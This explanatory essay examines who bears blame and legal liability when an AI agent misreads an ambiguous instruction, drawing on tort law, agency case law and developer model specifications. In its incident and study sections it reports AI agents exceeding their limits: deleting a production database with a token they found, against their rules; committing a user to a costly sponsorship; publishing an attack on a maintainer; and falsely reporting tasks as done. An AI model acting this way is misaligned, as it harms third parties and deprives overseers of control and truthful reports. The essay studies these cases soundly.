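# Who is to blame when an AI agent follows an ambiguous instruction and causes harm

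## The problem and the parties

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions on someone's behalf, using tools such as a database or an email account. People instruct these agents in ordinary language, which leaves much unspecified. An agent may act on an interpretation that fits the words but that the person never intended, and this may harm someone else. Tort law, which lets an injured person sue a wrongdoer for money, mainly determines who has to pay. The moral question of who deserves blame can have a different answer.

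In a hypothetical case, a firm's employee tells an AI agent to "clear out the inactive customer accounts". The employee means "archive accounts closed by the customer", but the agent permanently deletes every account with no login for 90 days. Some of those customers lose prepaid balances, which total $100,000.

### Where the words were open

"Clear out" has at least three possible meanings here: delete, archive or, if the account holds money, empty. "Inactive" can describe an account the customer has closed or one nobody has used lately. Philosophers of language call an expression with several meanings ambiguous.

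Even if the employee had meant "unused", "inactive" would still be vague. An account untouched for five years is plainly inactive, and one that its owner used this morning plainly is not, but the word doesn't set the cutoff at 90 days rather than 60 or 365. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) treats such borderline cases as the hallmark of vagueness, and gives "bald" as an example of a word that seems vague without being ambiguous. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), an ambiguous term requires a choice among separate meanings, while a vague term requires deciding whether a particular case falls under a meaning already settled. "Inactive" is both ambiguous and vague, so anyone who acts on it has to choose a meaning and then decide which accounts fit it.

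The instruction also left out prepaid balances and whether the firm might want the accounts back. Omitting something that matters is underspecification, and it can happen even when every word is clear. The setting fills many of these gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an order for filet mignon that doesn't specify whether the meat should be cooked. A restaurant customer who gets it raw will complain, but a butcher's customer won't. At the firm, "clearing out" accounts may for years have meant archiving them, and a long-serving colleague would know that. An AI agent would know it only if someone had provided that information.

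Researchers who test AI agents classify unclear instructions a little differently. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with information removed, reserves "underspecification" for requests that an agent cannot complete without the missing information. It uses "semantic ambiguity" for requests with several valid interpretations, each of which can lead to a complete answer. The deleted accounts mostly fall under semantic ambiguity, which helps explain why such a mistake is easy to miss, since the agent could finish the task and report it as finished. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle incomplete instructions, classifies them by whether the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. In the example, the goal was ambiguous and a constraint (leave accounts with money in them alone) was missing.

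The remedies differ too. Asking "archive or delete?" would have settled the ambiguity, and specifying a number of days would have settled the vagueness. It is harder to blame the employee for not mentioning the balances, because people rarely spell out a danger that has not occurred to them. If the database listed the balances, the agent had access to the relevant information that the instruction left out.

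### Literal misexecution and its neighbours

The deletion is an example of literal misexecution, which is a harmful act that fits the words of an instruction but not what the person giving it meant. An act fits the words if a competent speaker would accept that reading as possible, whether or not it was reasonable to act on. Other failures can cause the same loss of balances.

| Failure | Variant of the example | Relation to the instruction |
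|---|---|---|
| Literal misexecution | Told to "clear out the inactive customer accounts", the agent deletes every account with no login for 90 days. | Fits the words but not the meaning |
| Malfunction | Given the same instruction, the agent applies the 90-day rule, but a date error makes it delete accounts that customers used that morning. | Fits no reading of the words |
| Disobedience | Told to "archive the closed accounts and delete nothing", the agent deletes them. | Contradicts the words |
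| Exceeding the instruction | Told to "archive accounts closed by the customer", the agent does so, then also deletes the accounts of customers who are late in paying. | Adds an act that the words do not cover |

Better wording would have prevented the agent from taking the instruction too literally, but it would have done little about the other failures. In those, the employee's wording was clear enough, so any fault on the firm's side must lie elsewhere, for instance in the permissions it gave the agent.

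The hardest distinction to draw is between following an ambiguous instruction and exceeding one. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai give the example of a human assistant who has to send a document overnight. If nobody names a carrier, the assistant may choose one. If the limit is $100 and the deadline is 10 a.m., paying $95 when another carrier charges $75 is probably still within the assistant's authority, but paying $150 is not. The dollar limit makes this example easy to judge, but most instructions have no such limit.

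*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) separates the goal a user authorised from the means an agent selected, as when an agent told to arrange a speaking slot at Davos agreed to an expensive sponsorship. Yao proposes that courts examine the specific harmful step using the interaction log, the stored record of instructions, tool calls, approvals and results. They would check whether the user set an overall goal, whether a chain of smaller steps connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the agent had permission to take that step, and whether the step was high-risk, such as one that is irreversible or affects third parties, and taken without confirmation.

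The answer to each question is yes for the deleted accounts, assuming the firm had given the agent the power to delete. On Yao's scheme, the agent was still pursuing the employee's goal, but by means the employee never had a chance to approve. Yao concedes that ordinary language can place such an act either inside or outside the scope of an authorisation. So the employee did not necessarily authorise deletion just because "clear out" covers it.

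### The parties and their disputes

The employee is the user, the person who gives the instruction. The firm is the deployer, the business that puts the agent to work, and also the principal, on whose behalf the agent acts. A shopkeeper who runs an agent alone would be all three. The developer is the company that builds the underlying model or the agent product, and a different company may build each. The customers are outsiders, since they neither gave the instruction nor supplied the agent.

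Nobody can usefully sue an AI agent. A human assistant who spends $150 against a limit of $100 may have to make up the difference, but an AI agent has no money to pay it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) notes that AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system, so they can have tasks but no legal duties. The word "agent" is misleading here because in law an agent is a person who consents to act for another and owes them duties, including loyalty. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. Today's AI agents do far more than the programs DeMott was describing, but the legal point does not depend on how capable the software is. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) therefore uses agency law as a list of harms to avoid and advises against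 applying it directly to software.

A California statute, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomous operation as a defence in itself. Yao observes that the statute does not settle how to divide responsibility among the people involved.

The customers want their $100,000 back from whichever party can pay. They had no part in choosing the agent or the wording of the instruction. They paid the firm in advance under a contract, but they probably have no contract with the developer. Porter and colleagues point out that, with very limited exceptions, only the parties to a contract owe each other duties under it.

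The user's side has a separate dispute with the developer. Suppose the firm repays the customers and then asks the developer to reimburse it. The firm will argue that a well-designed agent would have asked before permanently deleting anything. The developer will answer that the employee could have typed "archive". The ambiguity is central to this dispute, but it hardly matters to the customers whose reading was better.

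What the user could see also matters in this second dispute. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers agents that start other agents and hide what those agents do. If the developer's design kept the user from seeing the harmful conduct, the article argues, the user's failure to step in cannot count as a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. That seems right, but it covers only the failure to step in. An employee who could not see the deletions happening is not at fault for failing to stop them, but may still be at fault for the wording that led to them.

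### Grounds for owing money

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what a claimant must ordinarily prove: that the defendant owed the claimant a duty and breached it, that the claimant suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury. The customers might say that the firm was careless to let an agent delete records without a confirmation step, where the agent must describe an action and get approval before taking it. They might say the same of the developer that designed the agent.

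Both defendants could reply that they did not foresee this particular chain of events. Yao sees this as a serious difficulty because a user cannot predict the path an agent will take and a developer cannot predict every response to a new instruction. Some legal scholars answer that courts can assess foreseeability more generally, because misread instructions are foreseeable as a class even if this one was not. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but doubts that a court can use it to divide fault among several parties.

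The type of loss is a bigger problem for the customers, because the deletion cost them money but injured nobody. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are generally less willing to hear negligence claims for pure economic loss than for personal injury or property damage. The customers can get around this obstacle in a claim against the firm because they have a contract with it, but the obstacle could be serious in a claim against the developer. It would disappear if the agent had deleted a hospital's allergy records and a patient had been harmed as a result.

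Strict liability does not depend on proof of carelessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) illustrates the idea with a person who makes a mess on a neighbour's land and has to clean it up, however hard that person tried not to make it. Someone who blasts with dynamite has a duty not to injure others by blasting, however carefully they do it, while a driver has only a duty not to injure others by driving carelessly. Product liability is the form of strict liability that matters most for AI agents. Under it, the customers would still have to show that the developer sold a product, that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss.

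Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong because of the relation between them. In the standard example, an employer is liable for a crash that an employee causes while driving on company business. If an employee carelessly instructs an AI agent, the firm will ordinarily be liable for that carelessness in the same way, even if it was not at fault. The doctrine fits the agent's own act less well, because an AI agent is not a person who can commit a wrong.

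An employer is normally not vicariously liable for harm an employee causes after abandoning the job for a private errand, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao would extend this rule to AI agents, making the developer liable instead of the user when an agent drifts away from any goal the user endorsed. DeMott rejects the comparison, arguing that a malfunctioning program is a faulty instrument and that its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument. The disagreement matters less for the deleted accounts, because the agent was still doing its assigned task when it deleted them.

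### Causing, owing and deserving blame

Someone can cause a harm without owing money for it or deserving blame. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test, the causes of the lost balances include the agent's deletion, the employee's wording, the firm's permissions and the developer's design. They also include each customer's failure to log in for 90 days, which nobody would call a wrong.

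A person can owe money without deserving blame. The newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes the leading case on carelessness, in which a farmer's hayrick was at risk of catching fire by itself. He tried to reduce the risk but made it worse, and the fire burned down a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but held him liable anyway, because negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes remarked that a man born clumsy may be excused "in the courts of heaven", but his slips trouble his neighbours just as much. An employee who honestly thought the instruction "clear out" was unambiguous could likewise owe money without deserving blame, as could a firm that has to pay for that employee's mistake.

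A party can also be to blame without owing compensation. A developer that left out a confirmation step to make its agent look faster might deserve a good deal of blame, but owe the customers nothing in negligence if a court applied the usual rule on economic loss.

Ordinary people assign blame differently from the way the law assigns liability. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to generate money, which the system did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI system an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45, although of the two, only the user could be held liable in court. In a second experiment, some participants read a version in which the user had also specified the hacking. They blamed the user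 more, with average ratings of 87 for the user and 47 for the AI system.

The case of the deleted accounts falls somewhere between these stories. The employee used a verb that can include deletion but did not specifically ask for deletion, and deleting old accounts, unlike hacking a bank, is not wrong in itself. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants rated the developer as a strong cause of the harm and lowered their causal rating of the user, but not of the AI system. If jurors reason as these online participants did, a user could benefit from bringing the developer into the case.

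## How an ambiguous instruction becomes a harmful act

After receiving an instruction, an AI agent processes the words along with whatever context it has, fills in what they leave open, divides the goal into steps, picks a tool for each step and then acts, sometimes after asking for approval. Yao points out that the agent can depart from what the user meant, or from what the developer expected, at any of these stages. Different people could have prevented the harm at different stages, and they did not all have the same information.

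### From the words to the deletion

When the employee types "clear out the inactive customer accounts", the model also receives standing instructions from the developer and the firm, and often notes from earlier sessions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent. OpenClaw keeps the agent's operating instructions and a profile of its user in text files, and adds them to the model's input on every turn.

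The firm could have used such a file to explain that "clearing out" an account means archiving it. That would have taken a minute, and the developer could not have done it because it doesn't know the firm's habits. The employee could have prevented the harm with even less effort by typing "archive", but only if they had realized that "clear out" might mean something else. People easily miss ambiguity in their own words because they already know what they mean.

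The model then has to fill the gaps. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Someone who sends an agent for groceries presumably wants the best price, but just after a bird flu outbreak the agent has to weigh a high price against going without a staple food, and the instruction alone doesn't show which the person would choose. The firm's agent had an easier problem, because it could have looked up the prepaid balances.

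The developer has the most influence over how a model fills gaps in an instruction. Although it knows nothing about this firm, it knows that people use phrases like "clear out" loosely, and it can train the model to check what is at stake before settling on a meaning. The developer can spread the cost of training and testing over all its customers, and the check itself takes one database query. Riedl and Desai argue that training models to follow instructions already makes them better at inferring what a request leaves out, but they still expect accidents when an agent does not understand the consequences of its actions.

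Next, the agent plans its steps. The plan could be as short as finding every account with no login for 90 days, deleting them and reporting back. A safer plan would first save a copy of the accounts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, recommends making a backup before any irreversible step, doing a dry run and documenting what the agent did. A developer can build these precautions into its agent. The firm can also keep backups that the agent cannot reach, which takes some storage but doesn't require predicting how the agent might misread an instruction.

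Which tools an agent uses depends largely on the permissions the firm has granted. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the example of an employee who wants a draft reply to a customer complaint. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the company that built the application has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent sends the customer someone else's private information, the employee's request explains very little of what went wrong.

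The firm with the inactive accounts could have let its agent archive records but not delete them. It only needed to know that the agent's ordinary work didn't require deletion, not to foresee that anyone would say "clear out". But when the firm did want to delete something, an employee would have to do it by hand or grant the agent temporary permission.

A confirmation step is the last chance to prevent the harm. By this point the agent has chosen a specific action, and the employee can check it against what the instruction was supposed to mean. This takes a few seconds, or a night if the agent is working while the employee sleeps. The employee would have said yes to "Ready to clear out the inactive accounts?" because that wording repeats the ambiguity. But if the agent had said it was about to permanently delete every account with no login for 90 days, including accounts holding $100,000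 in prepaid balances, the employee would almost certainly have stopped it. Courts judging an agent's design can weigh the burden of such a step against the harm it would prevent.

### What developers tell their models

In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. If the intent is still unclear, the model should either give an answer that works on more than one reading or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. A model acting on someone's behalf should be more cautious and minimise any irreversible harm that a misunderstanding could cause.

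OpenAI also warns its models against reading too much into an instruction. If a user describes a difficult situation with a peer, the model may suggest how to approach that person, but it must never decide on its own to message the peer. It may consider the user's wider goals when interpreting an instruction, but it may not pursue them in ways the instruction neither states nor logically requires.

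OpenAI's list of risks includes a case much like the deleted accounts, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. In another example, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional emails from the last six months. Although this user said "delete", OpenAI wants the agent to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing and to offer to archive the emails instead, in case it makes a mistake. By that standard, an agent told only to "clear out" customer accounts should certainly have asked before deleting them.

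These examples could matter in a lawsuit, because a developer that has published a warning about this kind of misreading will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. But the Spec describes OpenAI's goals, and the company acknowledged in the 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully reflect them. A user who treated the Spec as a promise would be expecting too much.

OpenAI has updated the Spec more than once since then. On October 29, 2026, it reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models taking more consequential actions have to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on the dangers of two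 extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not fully anticipate, and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs.

OpenAI's solution is for the model to point out what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to the user. For the inactive accounts, the agent would have told the employee about the prepaid balances. Silently refusing to delete any account with money in it would also have protected the customers, but the agent would have made the firm's decision for it.

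Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older desktop example has the same problem. Hardly anyone who asks for a tidy desktop wants to lose every file on it, so the right answer is obvious. But some firms do want to delete accounts that nobody has used for 90 days, and an agent that always assumed otherwise would get those cases wrong.

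The new version also changes who can turn off the rule on controlling side effects, such as deleted files or unplanned spending. It used to be a root-level rule, which neither users nor businesses building on the model could override. It is now a user-level rule, which users can explicitly override. Under the 2025 scheme, those businesses can override user-level defaults too. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though according to an AI model consulted for the article, it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change may still affect blame, because a firm that has told its agent to delete records without asking is in a weaker position to complain about the developer than a firm that left the default alone.

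Anthropic relies less on detailed rules for its Claude models. In training, it uses *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Under the constitution, Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally. When it introduced the document, Anthropic explained that specific rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in unanticipated situations or when a model follows them too rigidly. The company therefore reserves absolute rules for some especially high-stakes behaviours and otherwise tries to explain its reasons, so that the model can apply them to new situations.

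That approach seems well suited to ambiguous instructions, because nobody could write a rule for every phrase like "clear out". It may also make fault harder to prove. The parties can check the interaction log to see whether an agent broke a rule like "never delete customer records without asking", but if the developer asked for good judgment instead, they will have to argue about what good judgment required. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, so even training that follows the document closely does not guarantee that Claude will read a given instruction sensibly.

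### Whether agents ask, and what asking costs

Shapira and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands on a virtual machine, in some cases with administrator rights. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

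OpenClaw lets an agent wake up at regular intervals and continue a task by itself, but the agents rarely used this feature. They tended to ask their human operators for detailed instructions, even when an operator had told them to act autonomously. Bugs in the scheduling system may explain part of this, although the pattern continued after the researchers fixed their set-up.

Even an agent that asks many questions may take a drastic step when a question would have been far more useful. One agent had to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its entire email client without properly checking whether the sensitive information was gone.

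Part of the explanation may be that an agent can stop when it gets stuck without being able to recognise a bad idea. Shapira and colleagues use a scale of autonomy from level 0 to level 5 and place their agents at level 2. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a task, while an agent at level 3 can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. A level 2 agent may stop when a password is missing, because it can't continue. If it has misread "inactive", nothing stops it, because it can delete the wrong accounts as easily as the right ones.

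The user may not discover the mistake afterwards either. In several of the case studies, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. An employee who reads "inactive accounts cleared" does not learn which accounts the agent chose or what it did to them, and the report itself might be false.

The experiment's eleven case studies are good evidence that agents with broad permissions can do serious damage without asking first. But they don't establish how often agents would misread an ordinary user's request, so a court couldn't use them to estimate what share of agents would have asked before deleting the accounts. The researchers were looking for vulnerabilities, often by impersonating people or otherwise manipulating the agents, and one example is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability.

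If agents had to ask about everything, an employee who received 200 approval requests a day and spent ten seconds on each would spend more than half an hour answering them. The agents would also have to wait for every answer, which would defeat much of the purpose of giving them long tasks.

OpenAI warns that repeatedly asking for confirmation of trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything automatically. The confirmation step would then protect nobody, but the interaction log would still show that the user approved the deletion. A developer could use that approval to blame the user, even though the developer's own design had made careful reading unrealistic.

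OpenAI's alternative is for the user and the agent to agree on a task's limits before it starts. These limits cover which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it has to stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an agent to book a business trip to London. The agent replies with a single proposal that covers flights, hotel and local transport, and sets a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. It asks for approval before booking anything. The user can then correct the agent's draft instead of having to think of every limit.

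Agreeing on a task's scope in advance works well when the main danger is one the agent can list beforehand, such as spending too much. It works less well for a danger that appears halfway through the task. An agent might propose deleting inactive accounts, get approval and only then discover that some of them hold money. OpenAI requires an agent to get fresh approval before going beyond the agreed scope, but that helps here only if the scope excluded accounts with balances.

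### Three incidents

Three incidents from 2026 became well-known examples of agents doing what nobody wanted. Only one of them comes close to literal misexecution.

The clearest case of disobedience happened in late April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In Brinsa's account, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing. It ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it without being asked. In an unrelated file, it found a token (a digital key) for the company's cloud provider and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. The deletion took about nine seconds and required no confirmation.

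PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules. After breaking them and deleting the volume, the agent wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated. Because the model generated the confession after the event, it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but it fits Brinsa's view that the instructions were not the problem. The agent both contradicted its rules and went beyond its task, so clearer wording would probably have achieved little. Other precautions did not depend on predicting how the agent would interpret its instructions. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored the backups elsewhere, and the cloud provider could have required a second step before deleting a volume.

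The incident also complicates a claim made in September 2026 by Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. He said that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. Brinsa observes that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. Whether it did what it was "told" depends on whether that means its instructions or its permissions.

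The Davos agent exceeded its instruction. Yao retells the story from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum. Overnight, the agent approached people with links to the forum and struck a deal with a Swiss businessman. When Heyneman woke up, it had committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He told the organisers that he didn't have the money, and they threatened to keep him out. He eventually paid almost 4,000 euros to attend.

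Heyneman had asked for a speaking opportunity but had given no indication that he would pay a five-figure sum for it. A competent English speaker would not ordinarily take "arrange a speaking opportunity" as permission to spend $31,000. The agent's reading could be described as overly literal, because sponsoring an event can be a way of getting to speak at it, but the agent added a commitment that the words did not cover. The human assistant in Riedl and Desai's example does something similar by overspending on a courier, except that here nobody had named a limit.

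Heyneman could have set a spending limit in a few words. The developer could have required the agent to get approval before committing a user to any large payment. The developer couldn't know what Heyneman could afford, but it didn't need to, since few people want software to spend that much while they are asleep. Waiting for approval would have delayed the deal until morning, and at worst he would have lost a sponsorship he didn't want.

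The attack on Shambaugh, a software maintainer, is harder to classify. In February 2026 he reported that a coding agent had written and published a personalised "hit piece" after its contribution to a project was rejected. According to the account Yao summarises, the agent's operator had given it broad autonomy to find bugs, propose code changes, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and write blog posts. The operator used minimal prompts and did not review the post before it appeared.

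If the instructions were that broad, the post arguably fit their wording. The agent was allowed to respond to events on GitHub and to blog, and it wrote a blog post in response to a rejection on GitHub. The operator presumably did not mean it to attack anyone. That makes this the closest of the three incidents to literal misexecution, although the problem was how much the instructions left out rather than a word with two meanings. The classification would change if the operator's prompts had included a rule about treating people respectfully, because the agent would then have disobeyed it.

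The operator could have prevented the harm by reading each post before publication, which would have taken a few minutes per post. Knowing that the agent could publish statements about real people without anyone checking them was reason enough to do this, even if the operator could not predict a quarrel over rejected code. Shambaugh had no comparable opportunity, because a maintainer who rejects a contribution has no control over what the agent publishes next.

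## How the law treats human agents given ambiguous orders

Courts worked out who pays for a misread order long before AI agents existed. Nineteenth-century merchants instructed overseas agents by letter and later by telegram, and an agent with an unclear instruction might have to act before he could get an answer. If he guessed wrong, he and the merchant would each want the other to bear the loss.

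The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Ireland v Livingston* (1872). Courts still cite it for the rule that a principal who gives an ambiguous instruction cannot reject what an agent does on a reasonable reading of it, even if the principal meant something else. Lord Leggatt restated the rule in the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), saying that an agent who acts on an honest and reasonable understanding of an instruction does not break the contract with the principal.

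### How the rule works

A court starts with what the principal communicated, considering both the words and the circumstances. It then considers how a reasonable agent in that position would have understood the message, whatever the principal privately intended. The agent must also have honestly held that reading and acted on it, so someone who ignored an order can't avoid liability by finding an ambiguity in it afterwards. Finally, the court considers whether the agent should have asked what the order meant.

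An agent who interprets an ambiguous order reasonably, and asks first when a reasonable agent would, has actual authority, which is the power to act that an agent reasonably understands the principal to have given. The principal then bears the loss from any misunderstanding. If the interpretation was unreasonable, or the agent should have asked first, the agent bears the loss.

Judges have worded the rule differently, and the wording matters in cases of literal misexecution. In *Kinnear v. Powell* (1893), a New York court required the agent to adopt a "permissible construction" in good faith. The UK Supreme Court requires the agent's understanding to be reasonable as well as honest. Literal misexecution fits the words of the instruction by definition, so a court that took the New York wording at face value would nearly always excuse an honest agent. Under the UK wording, agents can lose even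 if the instruction allows the meaning they chose.

Neither version excuses an agent who departs from a clear order. An early American federal court, in *Loraine v. Cartwright*, held agents strictly to orders given in plain terms. The UK Supreme Court also holds banks to clear orders, since they act as their customers' agents when they make payments. Fraudsters had tricked Fiona Philipp into telling Barclays to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The bank phoned her before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. The court held that because her instructions were clear, Barclays had no duty to refuse them, even if it had grounds to suspect fraud.

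A bank's duty to take care covers only what the customer's instruction leaves open, such as the method of transfer or the meaning of an unclear phrase. An ambiguous order therefore gives an agent more freedom than a clear one, but the agent must use that freedom carefully.

### A telegram about coconut oil

In *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (1921), a court in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) considered the case of an agent who wasn't sure what his orders meant. Gordon Bonas represented Samuel Weiss, a London merchant, in India. At Easter 1916, Bonas cabled Weiss an offer of 150 tons of coconut oil from a Colombo dealer trading as Alim. Weiss's buyers had withdrawn for the holidays, so he cabled back, "Oil holidays. You cable Alim renew." Weiss wanted the offer renewed so that he could then look for a buyer.

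Bonas was unsure what the cable meant, so he forwarded it to the dealer and asked him to explain it. The dealer replied that Weiss presumably wanted him to renew the offer. Bonas accepted 150 tons at £57 10s a ton on Weiss's behalf, possibly without waiting for that reply. Weiss refused to confirm the purchase.

Chief Justice Bertram held Weiss to the contract. He accepted that the cable, read strictly, did not tell Bonas to buy anything. But he reasoned that cables are curt and leave the reader to fill gaps, and that Bonas could reasonably suppose he was to accept the offer once the dealer renewed it. Bertram acknowledged that he was extending the rule, which earlier judges had applied to words with two meanings, to an instruction that the words seemed to imply.

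Many users of AI agents write prompts as short as telegrams, so this extension could matter a lot. The Davos agent made a similar guess when it agreed to a sponsorship, but Bonas's was more plausible because Weiss had tried to buy the same quantity of oil from the same dealer earlier that month.

Bertram had other reasons for his decision. Weiss had described Bonas to the dealer as "our representative" and "our Madras house", so a reasonable business person would have believed that Bonas could buy on his behalf. Weiss later took delivery of 48 tons of the oil and accounted for it at the contract price, which amounted to approving the deal after the fact. Because the outcome did not depend on the ambiguity rule alone, the case is weaker support for that rule.

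The dealer sued, so the court did not have to decide whether Weiss could recover his losses from Bonas. Weiss would have had a decent argument, because Bonas knew he didn't understand the cable but asked the person selling the oil about it instead of the person who had sent it.

### When an agent should ask

Maritime law traditionally gave agents more freedom to act alone when the principal was hard to reach. The master of a damaged ship could mortgage it to pay for repairs, but only if he had no practical way to contact the owners and no other way to raise the money.

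In the Court of Appeal's *European Asian Bank AG v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Lord Justice Robert Goff wrote that where an ambiguity in instructions is obvious on the face of the document, "it may well be right" for the agent to get clarification before acting, if time permits. He added that modern communications strengthen the case for asking. Lawyers sometimes describe this as a duty to clarify, but Goff's wording allows for exceptions.

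The bank seeking payment in that case had checked before buying the documents under a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents specified documents. It had sent them to the bank that issued the letter and asked whether they were acceptable. The issuing bank led it to believe that it would be reimbursed, and the Court of Appeal held the issuing bank to that.

In *Credit Agricole Indosuez v Banque Nationale de Paris* (2001), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, Banque Nationale de Paris (BNP) acted on an ambiguous instruction without checking what it meant and lost about $1.33 million. Credit Agricole had issued a letter of credit whose payment clause mentioned both "negotiation" and "deferred payment", which are different arrangements. Under a negotiation credit, another bank can pay the seller early and recover the money from the issuing bank, even if the seller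 turns out to be a fraudster. Under a deferred payment credit, the seller has to wait until the due date, and a bank that pays early does so at its own risk. BNP paid the seller on the same day it told Credit Agricole that it had informed the seller of the letter's terms. The seller and the buyer turned out to be conspiring to defraud banks, and Credit Agricole refused to reimburse BNP.

The Singapore Court of Appeal decided that this was a deferred payment credit and that BNP had probably known it. As a fallback, the court considered the position if BNP had been acting as Credit Agricole's agent and had been unsure of its instructions. The judges wrote that the ambiguity was so obvious that any reasonable banker would have asked about it. They criticised BNP's "undue haste" and left it with the loss. The judges thought that BNP's agency covered only confirming the letter of credit, so their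 decision didn't depend on this argument, but it is a clear example of a court using Goff's limit against someone who failed to ask.

The limit is harder to apply when an instruction is only slightly odd, and judges can disagree about whether the agent should have asked about it. The UK Supreme Court describes a 1926 dispute in which a customer sent his bank a telegram telling it to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have noticed the possible mistake and asked him about it. The House of Lords later found that the bank had not breached its duty to take care, though it did not question that the duty existed.

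### The deleted accounts, with a human assistant

Suppose the employee had asked a human assistant to "clear out the inactive customer accounts". An assistant who had worked at the firm for years and knew that it always archived old accounts couldn't reasonably have taken this to mean "delete". A temp on their first day wouldn't know about the archiving and might reasonably read it that way, but nothing in the instruction suggested a cutoff of 90 days.

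The prepaid balances make the temp's position much worse. If the balances were on the screen, the temp could see that deleting the accounts might cost customers money. The task wasn't urgent, and the employee was easy to reach. On Goff's approach, the temp should have asked. As between the firm and the temp, the $100,000 loss would therefore fall on the temp, who is unlikely to have that much money.

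The result would reverse if the firm had deleted accounts after 90 days every quarter for the past three years and kept the balances in a billing system the temp couldn't open. The temp would then have had good reason to choose both deletion and the 90-day cutoff, and no warning that anything was wrong. The firm would bear the loss, even if the employee could prove that they had meant "archive" this time.

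The firm's silence after the deletion could matter too. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia considered an agency document that could reasonably be read as letting agents make provisional contracts that would bind their principals unless the principals objected. The court held that a jury could treat the principals' silence as agreement. A firm that learned exactly which accounts the assistant had deleted, and said nothing for a month, might similarly struggle to complain later. But a message reading "inactive accounts cleared" would not tell the firm enough for its silence to be strong evidence of agreement.

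These rules determine only whether the firm or its assistant bears the loss, so the firm can't use them as a defense against its customers' claims.

### What carries over to AI agents

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law and the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which covers the costs and trade-offs of delegating work, to identify several problems with AI agents, including unequal information, discretion and loyalty. In one example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, what conduct is off limits, when it should ask for consent or whether it may pass work to other agents.

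In the case of the deleted accounts, the agent and the employee each had information the other lacked. The agent could look up the balances, and the employee knew the firm's habits. If the agent had asked the employee one question before deleting the accounts, it would have had both.

The threat of having to pay gives a human assistant a reason to ask that question. Kolt warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents, because people cannot interpret the agents' decisions and the agents act at great speed and scale. An AI agent has no money to lose if it guesses wrongly, and a supervisor is unlikely to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, as the one at PocketOS did.

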